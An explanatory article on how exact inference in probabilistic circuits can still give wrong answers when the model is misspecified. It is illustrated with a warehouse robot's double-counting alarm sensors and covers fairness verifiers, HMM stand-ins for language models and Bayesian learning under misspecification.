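# Exact inference in a wrong world model: how far an auditor can trust the answers

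## What an exact answer tells you and what it leaves out

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every state that some part of the world could be in. People use such models to find out, for example, how likely a traffic jam is on a certain street at noon, or how likely a patient with certain test results is to have a disease. With most modern models, a computer can only approximate the answers. But probabilistic circuits, which computer scientists have built under several names since the early 2000s, have a structure that lets a computer calculate many answers exactly, apart from rounding.

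An exact answer computed from a model is a fact about that model, and it is a fact about the world only if the model matches the world on the point in question. Careful calculation cannot make the model match. This matters when, for instance, an auditor has to decide whether a warehouse robot can act on its estimate that nobody is standing in an aisle. The robot gets the estimate from its world model, which it uses to represent and predict its surroundings. P denotes the world distribution, the probabilities with which things happen in the setting the auditor cares about. Q denotes the model, a distribution that a learning algorithm has fitted to data.

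### The aisle and its two alarms

Suppose a person is in the aisle 10% of the time (event H). The robot has two alarm sensors. Sensor A fires with probability 0.9 if a person is there and 0.1 if not. Sensor B always copies A, perhaps because an installer wired both to one detector. The engineers who designed Q did not know this. Q has the right probabilities for each sensor alone, but in Q the two sensors are independent given H, meaning that once you know whether a person is there, A's reading gives no further information about B's.

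Three yes/no variables make eight possible states, and a joint distribution is simply the list of their probabilities.

| Person (H) | Sensor A | Sensor B | P (world) | Q (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | fires | fires | 0.09 | 0.081 |
| yes | fires | silent | 0 | 0.009 |
| yes | silent | fires | 0 | 0.009 |
| yes | silent | silent | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| no | fires | fires | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| no | fires | silent | 0 | 0.081 |
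| no | silent | fires | 0 | 0.081 |
| no | silent | silent | 0.81 | 0.729 |

A query is a question put to such a distribution. A marginal query covers only some of the variables, and its answer is the total probability of all the rows that fit. For example, adding up the rows in either column gives a probability of 0.18 that sensor A fires. A conditional query also includes evidence, meaning observed facts. To answer it, one keeps only the rows that fit the evidence and finds what share of their probability also fits the question, so a conditional probability is one marginal divided by another. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, reduces probabilistic reasoning essentially to these two operations. A query for the most probable state is answered by finding the largest entry, without adding anything up. Here that is the bottom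 row in both columns, where there is no person and no alarm.

Anyone can do this by hand for a table of eight rows, but with thirty yes/no variables the table has over a billion. People usually approximate instead, and Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck complain in *Probabilistic Circuits* that the approximations in modern generative models come with "little to no guarantees".

### Q as a circuit

A circuit replaces the table with a network of small calculations. At the bottom sit leaves, each holding a simple distribution, usually over one variable. (For a continuous quantity such as temperature the leaf gives a density, which is probability per unit of volume.) Above them, a product node multiplies its inputs, which amounts to treating them as independent. A sum node adds its inputs using non-negative weights that total 1, which amounts to mixing several cases in fixed proportions. Q needs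 one sum, two products and six leaves:

```
sum
 ├─ weight 0.1 ─ product
 │                ├─ leaf H: person present with probability 1
 │                ├─ leaf A: fires with probability 0.9
 │                └─ leaf B: fires with probability 0.9
 └─ weight 0.9 ─ product
                  ├─ leaf H: person present with probability 0
                  ├─ leaf A: fires with probability 0.1
                  └─ leaf B: fires with probability 0.1
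```

The alarms are independent within each product, but mixing the products at the top of the circuit makes them dependent overall. Under Q, both alarms fire together with probability 0.09. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.03.

To get the probability of a complete state, you evaluate the leaves at that state and work upwards through the circuit. To get a marginal, you do the same, but set every leaf whose variable is not in the query to 1, the total probability of its distribution. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes the computation as linear in the size of the circuit. This method works only if the circuit has two properties, both of which Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026) describe in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*.

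The circuit must be decomposable, meaning that the inputs of a product may not share a variable. Suppose a product has two leaves that both cover A, each with 0.9 for "fires" and 0.1 for "silent". Its true total over the two readings is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, but the shortcut puts 1 in both leaves and returns 1. The circuit must also be smooth, meaning that all inputs of a sum cover the same variables. A half-and-half sum of a leaf over A and a leaf over B has a true total of 2 over the four joint readings, but the shortcut again returns 1. Peharz thinks smoothness is a bit cosmetic, because a circuit that lacks it can be repaired. Decomposability matters more because it lets a sum over many variables be split into separate sums that the leaves can handle.

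If a circuit has both properties, summing out variables gives another circuit that has them. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) prove this for a broader class of circuits in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, and show that summing out takes time and space linear in the size of the original circuit. Finding the most probable state requires a third property, determinism, which means that for any complete state at most one input of each sum is above zero. When a circuit has all three properties, a single pass finds that state. Q is deterministic because its two H leaves exclude each other.

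### Both alarms fire

Now let both sensors go off and ask how likely it is that someone is in the aisle. The calculation takes two passes.

1. For "person present, both alarms", the left product gives 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the right product gives 0. The sum returns 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081.
2. For "both alarms", with H ignored, the H leaves take the value 1. The products give 0.81 and 0.01, and the sum returns 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09.
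3. Dividing, 0.081 / 0.09 = 0.90.

Peharz describes an equivalent method that reweights the sums to build a new circuit for the conditional distribution. Here the weights at the top change from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1.

When both alarms fire, the probability that a person is there is exactly 0.90 under Q but 0.50 in the world. It is 0.50 because the P column has two rows in which both alarms fire, each with probability 0.09, and a person is present in one of them.

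Q's error comes from counting the same evidence twice. Before any alarm, the odds that a person is present are 1 to 9. An alarm is nine times as likely with a person present as without, so the first alarm brings the odds to 1 to 1. Q is correct up to this point, since Q and P both give a probability of 0.50 given A alone. Q then multiplies the odds by nine again for the second alarm. In the world, the second alarm only repeats the first, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1.

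Q gives the correct marginals for H, A and B, and the correct joint distribution of H with each sensor separately. An engineer who tested the sensors one at a time against a log of who was in the aisle would therefore pass them both. Q is wrong only about the relation between A and B, but the answer to the robot's question depends on that relation.

### Two errors in one number

The error in any computed answer splits into two parts:

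computed answer − truth = (computed answer − Q's answer) + (Q's answer − truth)

The first bracket is the solver error, and the second is the model error. Choi and colleagues' definition of exact inference requires answers to be faithful to the model's distribution, so it restricts only the solver error. For the robot, the solver error is 0 and the model error is 0.40, which gives a total error of 0.40.

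An approximate solver would add its own error. Suppose it draws 1,000 random states from Q. About 90 of them will have both alarms on, and the share of those with a person present will typically miss 0.90 by about 0.03. If the share comes out at 0.86, it is a worse estimate of the probability under Q but, by luck, a slightly better estimate of the probability in the actual aisle, because the sampling error and the error in Q have opposite signs and offset each other.

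Model error has three main sources. The source in the aisle example is a family that is too narrow. A family is the set of all distributions a model can produce when its numbers change but its structure stays fixed. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines a family as misspecified if no setting of the numbers gives the world distribution. Q's family is misspecified because it makes A and B independent given H. Two such sensors could agree every time only if each were fully predictable from H, and A is not.

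A different circuit would avoid that. A sum of four products, one for each row of the P column that is above zero, represents P perfectly and would return 0.50. According to Peharz, circuits can in principle represent any distribution, though perhaps only at an infeasible size. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that it is NP-hard to approximate arbitrary distributions, even to within a modest fixed error, with any model that computes marginals efficiently. So no efficient general method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. This is a worst-case result and implies little about two sensors in an aisle. But Sidheekh and Natarajan also find limits in practice, reporting that the fit often levels off as a circuit is enlarged, while inference stays exact.

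Too little data is a separate problem, and it can make a model wrong even when its family is adequate. The state "person present, alarms silent" has probability 0.01, so a log of 100 records contains no example of it about 37% of the time. A model fitted by counting would then almost always assign zero probability to the sensors missing someone. More records fix this, but not a family that is too narrow. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) has a similar split in its bound for a learner that starts from wrong assumptions, where one term depends on the amount of data and the other is irreducible.

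The world can also change after the engineers collect their data. Suppose the warehouse moves its restocking into the robot's shift, so people are now in the aisle 30% of the time. After one alarm, the probability that a person is there is now 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. Q still gives 0.50, which was the right answer before the change.

### Measuring the distance between Q and P

A single query compares Q and P at one point. To compare them as wholes, people mostly use two measures.

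Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For the aisle it is 0.18. P and Q differ most on the event "the sensors disagree", which never happens in the world but has probability 0.18 under Q. The robot's answer was off by 0.40, more than twice as much. The error can exceed the distance because total variation only limits errors in probabilities calculated without evidence, and conditioning on a rare event can magnify an error.

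KL divergence is the average log-probability lost by using Q when the data come from P. It averages log P minus log Q over all states, weighting each state by its probability in the world. For the aisle, it is 0.325 in natural logarithms. Leland and Choi call KL divergence the most common objective for learning probabilistic models. Maximum-likelihood learning, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model.

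Nobody can compute either number without knowing P. An engineer can compute held-out log-likelihood, the average log-probability that Q assigns to real records kept out of its training. Over a long log from the aisle, it would approach −0.975 per record. The best possible score is −0.650, which P itself would get, and the difference is the KL divergence of 0.325. But the engineer sees only the −0.975, which could equally come from a perfect model of a noisier aisle.

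### What exactness is good for

Peharz points out that one can often write down a graphical model (a network of variables and their direct dependencies) that is accurate but takes too much computation to run. A neural classifier takes little computation but answers only one question. A classifier trained to predict the person from the alarms cannot answer a query about one alarm given the other. A circuit represents the full joint distribution, and it answers marginal and conditional queries in one or a few passes.

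He also says plainly that if the model departs too far from reality, its inferences are worthless ("garbage in, garbage out"). For a prediction to leave no room for improvement, he writes, the joint distribution has to be the true one or a good enough approximation, the query has to use all the available information, and the calculation has to be exact. Using a circuit satisfies only the last of these conditions.

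The condition on information is easier to breach than it looks. If sensor B drops offline, the natural step of summing B out and conditioning on A is right only when the fact that the reading is missing has no bearing on the answer, as Peharz adds in a footnote. A sensor that loses its connection whenever somebody stands in front of it doesn't meet this requirement, but the circuit will still sum it out exactly.

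If total error is what matters, a richer model with an approximate solver might do better than a circuit that is exact but too simple. Choi and colleagues partly concede this when they remark that models have moved further from reliable reasoning as they have come closer to fitting the data. *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields* shows that when a system must use approximate methods both to learn a model and to predict with it, it can do better by learning the "wrong" model, even with unlimited data. The model's error offsets the solver's error, which happened by luck with the 0.86 but here results from how the model is learned. The theory of circuits doesn't rule this out, and it may be the better engineering choice for a system that only ever answers one kind of question.

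When model error and solver error offset each other, an auditor can't easily tell what to trust. A wrong answer could come from either error, and a right answer may become wrong when someone improves the model or the solver. Exact inference removes solver error, apart from rounding, so any disagreement between the answer and the world comes from the model. Researchers also use exact inference to isolate model error. *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (2013) describes an experiment on how different training objectives cope with misspecification. The experiment uses thirty-two random distributions over chains of binary variables and shifts part of the data by varying amounts, so that the model's structure no longer fits. It uses chains because they allow exact inference, which keeps approximation error out of the comparison.

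The robot's auditor can do something similar with one extra query, asking how likely B is to fire given that A has fired. The circuit returns 0.09 / 0.18, exactly 0.50, but the robot's log shows B firing every time A does. The auditor can make this comparison without a record of who was in the aisle. Since the solver cannot have caused the mismatch, the auditor can go straight to checking the assumption that links the two sensors.

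## Stating the claim about the world behind a query

Before an auditor can check the robot's 0.90 against the aisle, someone has to say what in the aisle it should match. Written as a claim that could turn out false, it might read:

> On night shifts in this warehouse between January and June, when both alarms went off by themselves, somebody was standing in the aisle 90% of the time.

Anyone with a camera could count, and in the world of the example they would get 50%. To get from the query to that sentence, the auditor has to write down four things that the query leaves open:

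- the population and the period it is about
- whether each variable measures the thing it is named after
- whether the question is about seeing something happen or making it happen
- whether the queried model is the system of interest or a stand-in for it

### Which people, which shifts

Suppose the log behind Q covers day and night shifts equally, with a person in the aisle 18% of the time by day and 2% by night. The average is the same 10% as before, and Q gives 0.50 after one alarm, which is correct for the log as a whole. But 0.50 is wrong for any single shift the robot works. The correct figure is about 0.66 (0.162 / 0.244) by day and about 0.16 (0.018 / 0.116) by night.

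A fairness verifier calculates how differently a decision-making program treats two groups of people. In research on these verifiers, the population is an explicit input, so one can see how much the result depends on it. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposed using a population model, a probability distribution over people, because a concrete data set may not represent the population. In the paper's hypothetical example, a government agency publishes such a model, perhaps based on census data, and every employer tests against it. Employers would then all use the same population, but someone would still have to check that it resembles the applicants for a given job.

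*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier called FairSquare. In its introductory example, the population model generates applicants with an ethnicity, a college rank (lower is better) and some years of experience, and adds 5 to the college rank of anyone in the minority. The decision program never reads ethnicity, and hires anyone who went to a top-five college or whose experience is high enough relative to their college rank. To count as fair, it must hire minority applicants at more than 0.9 times the rate of everyone else.

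FairSquare turns both programs into one logical formula. The formula's solutions fill a region in a space with one axis per random quantity, and the probability of an outcome is the volume of its region, weighted by probability density. FairSquare fills the region with non-overlapping boxes, whose weighted volumes are easy to compute. Their total is a lower bound on the probability, and doing the same outside the region gives an upper bound. Adding boxes tightens the bounds until the ratio of hiring rates is clearly above or below 0.9. The ratio here was below 0.9, but the program passed when the researchers changed it to count each year of experience five times.

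The first verdict depends on the 5 in the population model. If that number were 0, ethnicity would be unrelated to anything the program reads, and the original program's ratio would be exactly 1.

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested thirteen programs that predict high or low income, imagining that an employer used them to set salaries. To pass, a program had to give women the high salary at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. They learned three population models from the same data set: one with independent features, one that used a Bayesian network (a graphical model with directed links) to represent dependence between features, and the same network with an added constraint between two variables.

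| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Eleven programs passed when the variables in the population model were independent, and six of those failed once the model included dependence. Albarghouthi and colleagues call the independent case trivial because every program counts as fair under it. The eleven proofs were correct, but they gave no information about how the programs would treat actual women.

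Later verifiers change the method of calculation. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model and accepts an error probability of at most one in ten billion, whereas FairSquare never answers incorrectly. That difference is negligible next to six reversals out of eleven for someone deciding whether to trust a verdict. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which looks at fairness while a system is running, cites two more verifiers, both by Ghosh, Basu and Meel. One of them, Justicia, uses stochastic satisfiability. It turns the classifier into a logical formula and the features into variables that are true with stated probabilities, and a solver computes the probability that the formula holds. The stated probabilities are the population model. The other uses a graphical model, which can also represent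 dependence between features.

Sometimes the classifier is also the population model. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (2019) gives an algorithm that either verifies that a naive Bayes classifier is fair or finds patterns of discrimination in it. Naive Bayes assumes the features are independent given the class, as Q does with its sensors. A fairness proof within such a model can therefore contain the same double counting that produced the 0.90, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

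### Averages over people who are barely in the data

A related calculation gives a predictor's expected prediction, which is its average output over a learned distribution of inputs. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute it exactly when one circuit represents the input distribution and another is the regression model. Both circuits must split the variables according to the same tree. The algorithm can then match their nodes in pairs and break the average into averages over fewer variables, in time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. For classifiers that squash the circuit's output into a probability, the problem is NP-hard even with a shared tree, and the paper approximates the answer. *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees* (2020) extends the exact method to decision trees, for both regression and classification.

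Khosravi and colleagues apply the method to health insurance. For female smokers with one child, the average predicted cost is 30,974 dollars a year in the southeast of the United States and 27,250 in the southwest. Only four people in the data match the first description, and three match the second. The researchers present this as a reason to use the circuit, since it can answer even when few people in the data match. That is a fair point, but most of the answer then has to come from the circuit's assumptions about how these women resemble other customers. The claim behind the southeast figure is that this regression model would predict 30,974 dollars on average for such women if people's features were distributed as they are in the circuit. Anyone who reports the figure should also report that only four people in the data match the description.

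### Names and measurements

Suppose Q was trained on a log that recorded a person only when a reader detected a badge, and one person in five carries no badge. After alarm A, the model would give 0.072 / 0.18 = 0.40. This is the correct probability that a badge is in the aisle, but the robot's software calls the variable "person", and the probability that a person is there is 0.50.

A measurement can differ greatly from what its name suggests. In one version of the FairSquare tests, a "qualified" applicant is anyone aged 18 or over. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), which trains language models to reason in particular ways, counts a text as backtracking if it contains a phrase such as "going back" or "try another way". In *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs*, a talk on steering language models, Van den Broeck (2026) warns that a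 model can easily score as non-toxic by repeating one bland response or producing gibberish.

When the mismeasured property is the evidence in a query, there is a formula for the possible damage. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) proves it for models of sequences, though the argument works for any distribution. Conditioning on the coded property instead of the intended one shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of exactly

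1 − (probability that both properties hold) / (probability of the likelier one)

For badges and people this is 1 − 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.2. So if people without badges behave differently, a probability computed given "badge" can differ from the probability for people by as much as 0.2. The auditor has to get the overlap from another source, such as a camera, because a model trained on badges has no variable for people without them.

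### Seeing an alarm and setting it off

When alarm A goes off by itself, the probability that someone is in the aisle rises from 0.1 to 0.5. When a technician presses A's test button, the probability stays at 0.1, since the button doesn't put anyone in the aisle. The forced case is usually written P(H | do(A)) rather than P(H | A). *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) connects this do-operator to a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second. Forcing a variable amounts to deleting the arrows that point to it.

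The circuit can compute both answers. The observed case is an ordinary conditional query. For the forced alarm, one replaces both A leaves with "fires with probability 1" and keeps the top weights unchanged, so the probability of a person remains 0.1.

That replacement is correct only if people set off the alarm. Suppose instead that the alarm goes off at random 18% of the time, and a guard walks into the aisle to check on half of the alarms. If someone is also there in about 1.2% of the silent moments, every row of the P column stays the same. An engineer would fit the same circuit to the same log and get the same held-out log-likelihood, but now pressing the button does raise the probability of a person to 0.5. The engineer couldn't distinguish the two warehouses with any amount of passively recorded data, so the exact calculation needs a causal assumption from outside the circuit.

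The same goes for the link between the sensors. If both read one detector, B still fires 18% of the time when A's output is forced. If B reads A's output, B fires whenever A does. The logs are identical in both cases, but a technician can tell which is true by pressing A's button a few times and watching B.

The two kinds of question are easy to confuse. In the insurance example, the average predicted cost is 31,355 dollars for smokers and 8,741 for non-smokers, a difference of 22,614, while women and men differ by only 974. Khosravi and colleagues conclude that smoking "affects" costs much more than sex does. Their calculation compares smokers with non-smokers as they are, including any differences in age or region. An insurer could use it to compare two groups of customers, but not to work out how much costs would fall if a customer quit smoking. Almost every question a planning robot faces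 is about acting, and its actions can also change what it observes later.

### Exact answers about a stand-in

Engineers also fit circuits to other models when they cannot compute the answer to a query directly from the model they care about. A language model, for example, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. Finding the probability that the text will eventually contain a certain phrase would require adding up the probabilities of exponentially many continuations.

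Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, get around this with a system called Ctrl-G. They generate text with the language model and fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) to it. An HMM moves through a set of hidden states and emits a token at each step. It is a kind of probabilistic circuit, so it can give the exact probability that a text will meet a constraint. Ctrl-G then scores each candidate token by

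(language model's probability of the token) × (HMM's probability that the text will then meet the constraint)

Bayes' rule requires both probabilities to come from the language model. Van den Broeck, who worked on Ctrl-G, calls replacing one of them with the circuit's probability "abusing Bayes rule", and he calls the circuit a "tractable digital twin".

In a text-editing test, Ctrl-G met the required key phrases and lengths every time, while GPT-4 did so 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the task. But the perfect score doesn't show that the HMM resembles the language model, because even a badly fitted HMM would give a factor of zero to any token that makes the constraint impossible to meet. Zhang and colleagues ask whether an HMM can stay close enough to larger language models, but they judge this by the quality of the text and don't compare the probabilities. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive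 Language Generation* (2023) does report that, with Ctrl-G's predecessor, the text improved as the HMM fit GPT-2 Large better.

The best direct evidence comes from Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*. They gave an HMM distilled from GPT-2 Large the beginning of a sentence about either a coach or an employee being fired "after just one". The HMM's predictions for the next word were nearly the same in both cases, though "season" ought to be much more likely for a coach. Earlier text can affect an HMM's predictions only through its current hidden state, and the researchers prove that this limits the information to the logarithm of the number of states. Ctrl-G's HMM has 32,768 states, so the limit is 15 bits, however long the text.

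Yidou-Weng and colleagues improved the HMM by using the language model's internal representation of the text so far to set the probabilities of the hidden states. This reduced perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty) by 10–15% over whole continuations and by 60% for the next token. A 60% drop raises average log-probability by 0.92, so it lowers the KL divergence from GPT-2 Large by the same amount. KL divergence cannot be negative, so the ordinary HMM's divergence on the next token must be at least 0.92, nearly three times the 0.325 between P and Q in the aisle.

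Even so, the ordinary HMM steers well. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) describes the same swap for a property such as toxicity, using the HMM's expectation in place of the language model's. In tests by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, steering with the ordinary HMM cut average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.016, and the improved version cut it to 0.015. But steering only requires the HMM to push the text in the right direction, which takes far less accuracy than an auditor needs to quote the HMM's probability as a fact about the language model.

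One remedy is to correct the HMM-guided output with the language model's own probabilities. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) generate several texts at once with HMM guidance, then use those probabilities to reweight and resample them. On a task of writing database queries, a single guided sample without this correction was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% for simply blocking tokens that break the syntax. With four samples and reweighting, the guided method led by 67.9% to 65.4%. The uncorrected method trailed by only 18 questions out of 500, and a poor fit may not explain the whole gap, because the guide also gave extra weight to queries that the syntax checker could accept in several ways. On another task, with sixteen samples, an HMM with 1,024 states did about as well as one with 16,384 (71.5% and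 71.6%), so after enough correction the quality of the HMM hardly mattered.

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) deals with constraints that a text can satisfy in several ways, and guarantees an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε of the HMM's probability. A smaller ε tightens the bound on solver error but does not bring the HMM closer to the language model.

A stand-in can also go out of date. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control*, which counts certain phrases as backtracking, distils its HMM once from the initial language model and keeps using it while training changes that model. The training procedure can correct for the HMM's guidance because it has the exact probability of each token with and without that guidance. But the probability of backtracking that the HMM computes is still based on an approximation of the language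 model before this training.

An auditor can measure the gap for a particular query by sampling from the language model. She gives it the opening text, generates 1,000 continuations, and compares the share that meets the constraint with the HMM's answer. Sampling gets expensive for events that happen once in 100,000 texts, and an exact calculation would be most useful for these rare events.

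## Finding out why the model is wrong and whether more data would help

A camera in the aisle shows a person at half of the double alarms, but the circuit returns a probability of 0.90. The engineer will probably offer to refit Q on a log ten times as long. That would not change the answer, because Q is already the model that learning would produce from an infinitely long log.

### What learning settles on

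Q's structure leaves five numbers free: the probability of a person, and each sensor's probability of firing with and without one. Since Q multiplies its leaves, the average log-probability of a record, which maximum-likelihood learning maximises, splits into three terms:

average of log Q(H) + average of log Q(A | H) + average of log Q(B | H)

Each term is highest when its numbers equal the frequencies in the log, so learning here means counting. A long log gives 0.1 for a person, and 0.9 and 0.1 for each sensor, the same numbers as in Q. No term compares A with B, so their perfect agreement does not affect the fit.

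Q is therefore the member of its family closest to P in KL divergence, and the remaining 0.325 is due to the missing link. This is how much A's reading would help predict B once H is known. Because B copies A, the reading would remove all the uncertainty about B given H, which is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325.

Under certain regularity conditions, Bayesian learning in other misspecified families also ends up at the KL-closest member. Jewson (2026), in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits this result to Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), among others. Halbert White published the counterpart for maximum likelihood in 1982. Jewson adds that more data reduce the influence of a bad starting assumption about the parameters, but generally don't help when the family doesn't contain the truth.

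KL divergence measures average fit over all records, but the auditor cares about one query. Q's family contains a circuit that gets this query right. If B's leaf fires with probability 0.18 whether or not anyone is there, the circuit ignores B and returns 0.50 for a double alarm. But its KL divergence is 0.471, too high for learning to select it. An engineer comparing held-out log-likelihoods would also reject it, because it scores −1.121 against the learned circuit's −0.975. There is a reason to reject it, since it returns only 0.10 when B is the only sensor online.

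Using a different distance might not help. If both alarms in the model fire exactly when a person is present, the model's total variation distance from P drops from 0.18 to 0.10, and its answer for a double alarm rises to 1.00.

Learning can also miss a member of the model family that fits well. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, retell an example by Lucien Birgé that uses 100 readings. Each reading has a 98% chance of falling uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and a 2% chance of falling between 0.1 and 0.9. The family contains only uniform distributions from 0 to some limit. A limit of 0.1 fits very well, with a squared Hellinger distance (a measure that runs from 0 to 1) below 0.0125. But maximum likelihood sets the limit at the largest reading, because any lower limit would give that reading a density of zero.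 If the largest reading is 0.6, the model puts five-sixths of its probability above 0.1, where the true probability is 2%. The average squared distance for maximum likelihood is above 0.38.

Khribch and Alquier build on earlier methods that replace the log-ratio between two candidate models with a score between −1 and 1, so that a single record can't outweigh all the others. A check that needs less computation is to drop the few most extreme records and refit. If the answer changes a lot, the problem is how the learning algorithm weighs records, and a wider family of models may not be needed.

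### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Bayesian learning keeps a distribution over the five numbers. It starts from a prior, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability of the log under each setting of the numbers), and rescales the product to get a posterior. Inference can then be exact both in the answer a given circuit returns and in the posterior over circuits. For Q's family, an engineer can compute both with hardly any approximation.

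With 10,000 records, the 95% posterior interval for the robot's question runs from about 0.89 to 0.91. With a million records, it runs from 0.899 to 0.901. The true value is 0.50, so more data only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

The interval is too narrow even for estimating 0.90. If the family were fitted to many separate logs of 10,000 records, the answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.0067, but the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.0052. The posterior is computed as if the columns for A and B were independent sources of information about how reliable the alarms are, but B's column is a copy, so whenever chance makes A's estimate too high, B's is too high as well. As a result, a 95% interval contains 0.90 in only about 87% of logs.

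Jewson gives the general form of this failure. In a long log, the posterior's covariance is J⁻¹, where J measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. But the estimates vary from log to log with covariance J⁻¹VJ⁻¹, called the sandwich covariance, where V measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between records. In a correct model V equals J, so the two formulas agree.

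A common repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w below one, which widens the posterior. For the robot's question the right power is 0.6, which restores the interval's 95% coverage of the value 0.90. But the posterior for the probability of a person was already the right width, and w = 0.6 makes it 29% too wide. Jewson notes that a single power cannot in general fix every parameter. No reasonable power brings the interval near 0.50, either.

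An auditor can use such an interval to estimate roughly how far more records of the same kind would move the answer. The interval gives no information about the distance from Q to P.

### When the posterior drifts away from the best member

The convergence results depend on conditions that can fail in quite ordinary models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; much revised in 2017) reports simulations with linear regression. The candidate models predicted a quantity from up to 50 inputs, and all of them assumed that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

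The simulated world violated only that assumption. For each data point, the researchers tossed a fair coin. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The model family contained the correct prediction rule, which uses those four inputs, and the easy points at zero lay exactly on it.

Even so, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs as data came in. Up to 100 data points, the squared error was about three times that of the best member, and the error the posterior predicted was too low. When the noise really was the same everywhere, Bayesian inference worked very well. In the misspecified case, it eventually recovered with 50 inputs but took much longer with 100. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, though their only evidence is from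 simulations.

This happens because a Bayesian prediction is a mixture of many models, and the mixture can have a shape that no single model in it has. Roughly, many complicated curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere combine into a prediction that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which matches the real noise. The mixture therefore gets an excellent log-probability score even though its average curve is poor, so an auditor who looked only at held-out log-likelihood would see nothing wrong.

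The repair, SafeBayes, again raises the likelihood to a power below one, and it chooses the power from the data. For each candidate power, it scores how well the posterior predicts each record from the ones before it. The score averages the logarithm of the probability over the posterior, whereas the usual score takes the logarithm of the average probability. This penalises a posterior spread over models that make different predictions. In one version of the experiment, with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4. It brought the error close to the optimum and did little harm when the model was correct. Choosing the power by the usual Bayesian score or by cross-validation with log-probability failed, but cross-validation with squared error worked.

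Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and do not settle how often real data behave this way. They had explicit formulas for both posteriors, so the improvement came entirely from computing a different posterior, not from replacing exact inference with an approximation.

### Matching the model to an approximate solver

The earlier example of a deliberately wrong model that suits an approximate solver is closer to an argument against exact inference. The method in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields* picks parameters so that the approximate solver, run on the learned model, reproduces the marginals seen in the data.

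The task is to clean up a noisy signal. If a new observation is pure noise, the model's error and the solver's error cancel completely, and the prediction is as good as one from exact inference in the true model. If the observation is nearly perfect, the model hardly matters. For noise levels between these extremes, the paper proves a limit on the loss. In tests on a grid of 64 variables, the matched method stayed stable as the links between neighbours grew stronger. Belief propagation, a common alternative that passes messages between neighbouring variables, sometimes had a mean squared error 50% above the optimum.

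That optimum is exact inference in the true model, and no method can achieve a lower average squared error. So the paper supports approximation where exact calculation takes too much computation, but a circuit already makes exact calculation feasible.

### Nearly exact neural networks on corrupted images

The most direct evidence against exactness comes from Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over a posterior on the network's weights. Nobody can compute that average exactly, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came unusually close in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used 512 specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Most of the predictions had converged, though some individual weights had not. These networks did better than networks trained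 the standard way on ordinary test data, but surprisingly badly on data from a shifted source.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They compare the near-exact network with a point estimate, the single most probable setting of the weights. On a standard set of small photographs, the near-exact network was over 5% more accurate than the point estimate. When the test photographs were heavily pixelated, the near-exact network got 44% right and the point estimate got 69%.

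The mechanism is easiest to see with handwritten digits. In the standard dataset, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so the training images contain no information about it, and its exact posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random weight there, which affects the prediction if noise brightens the corner of a test image. The point estimate has a weight of zero, where the prior peaks, so the corner doesn't affect its prediction. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same happens with any combination of inputs that is constant across the training data.

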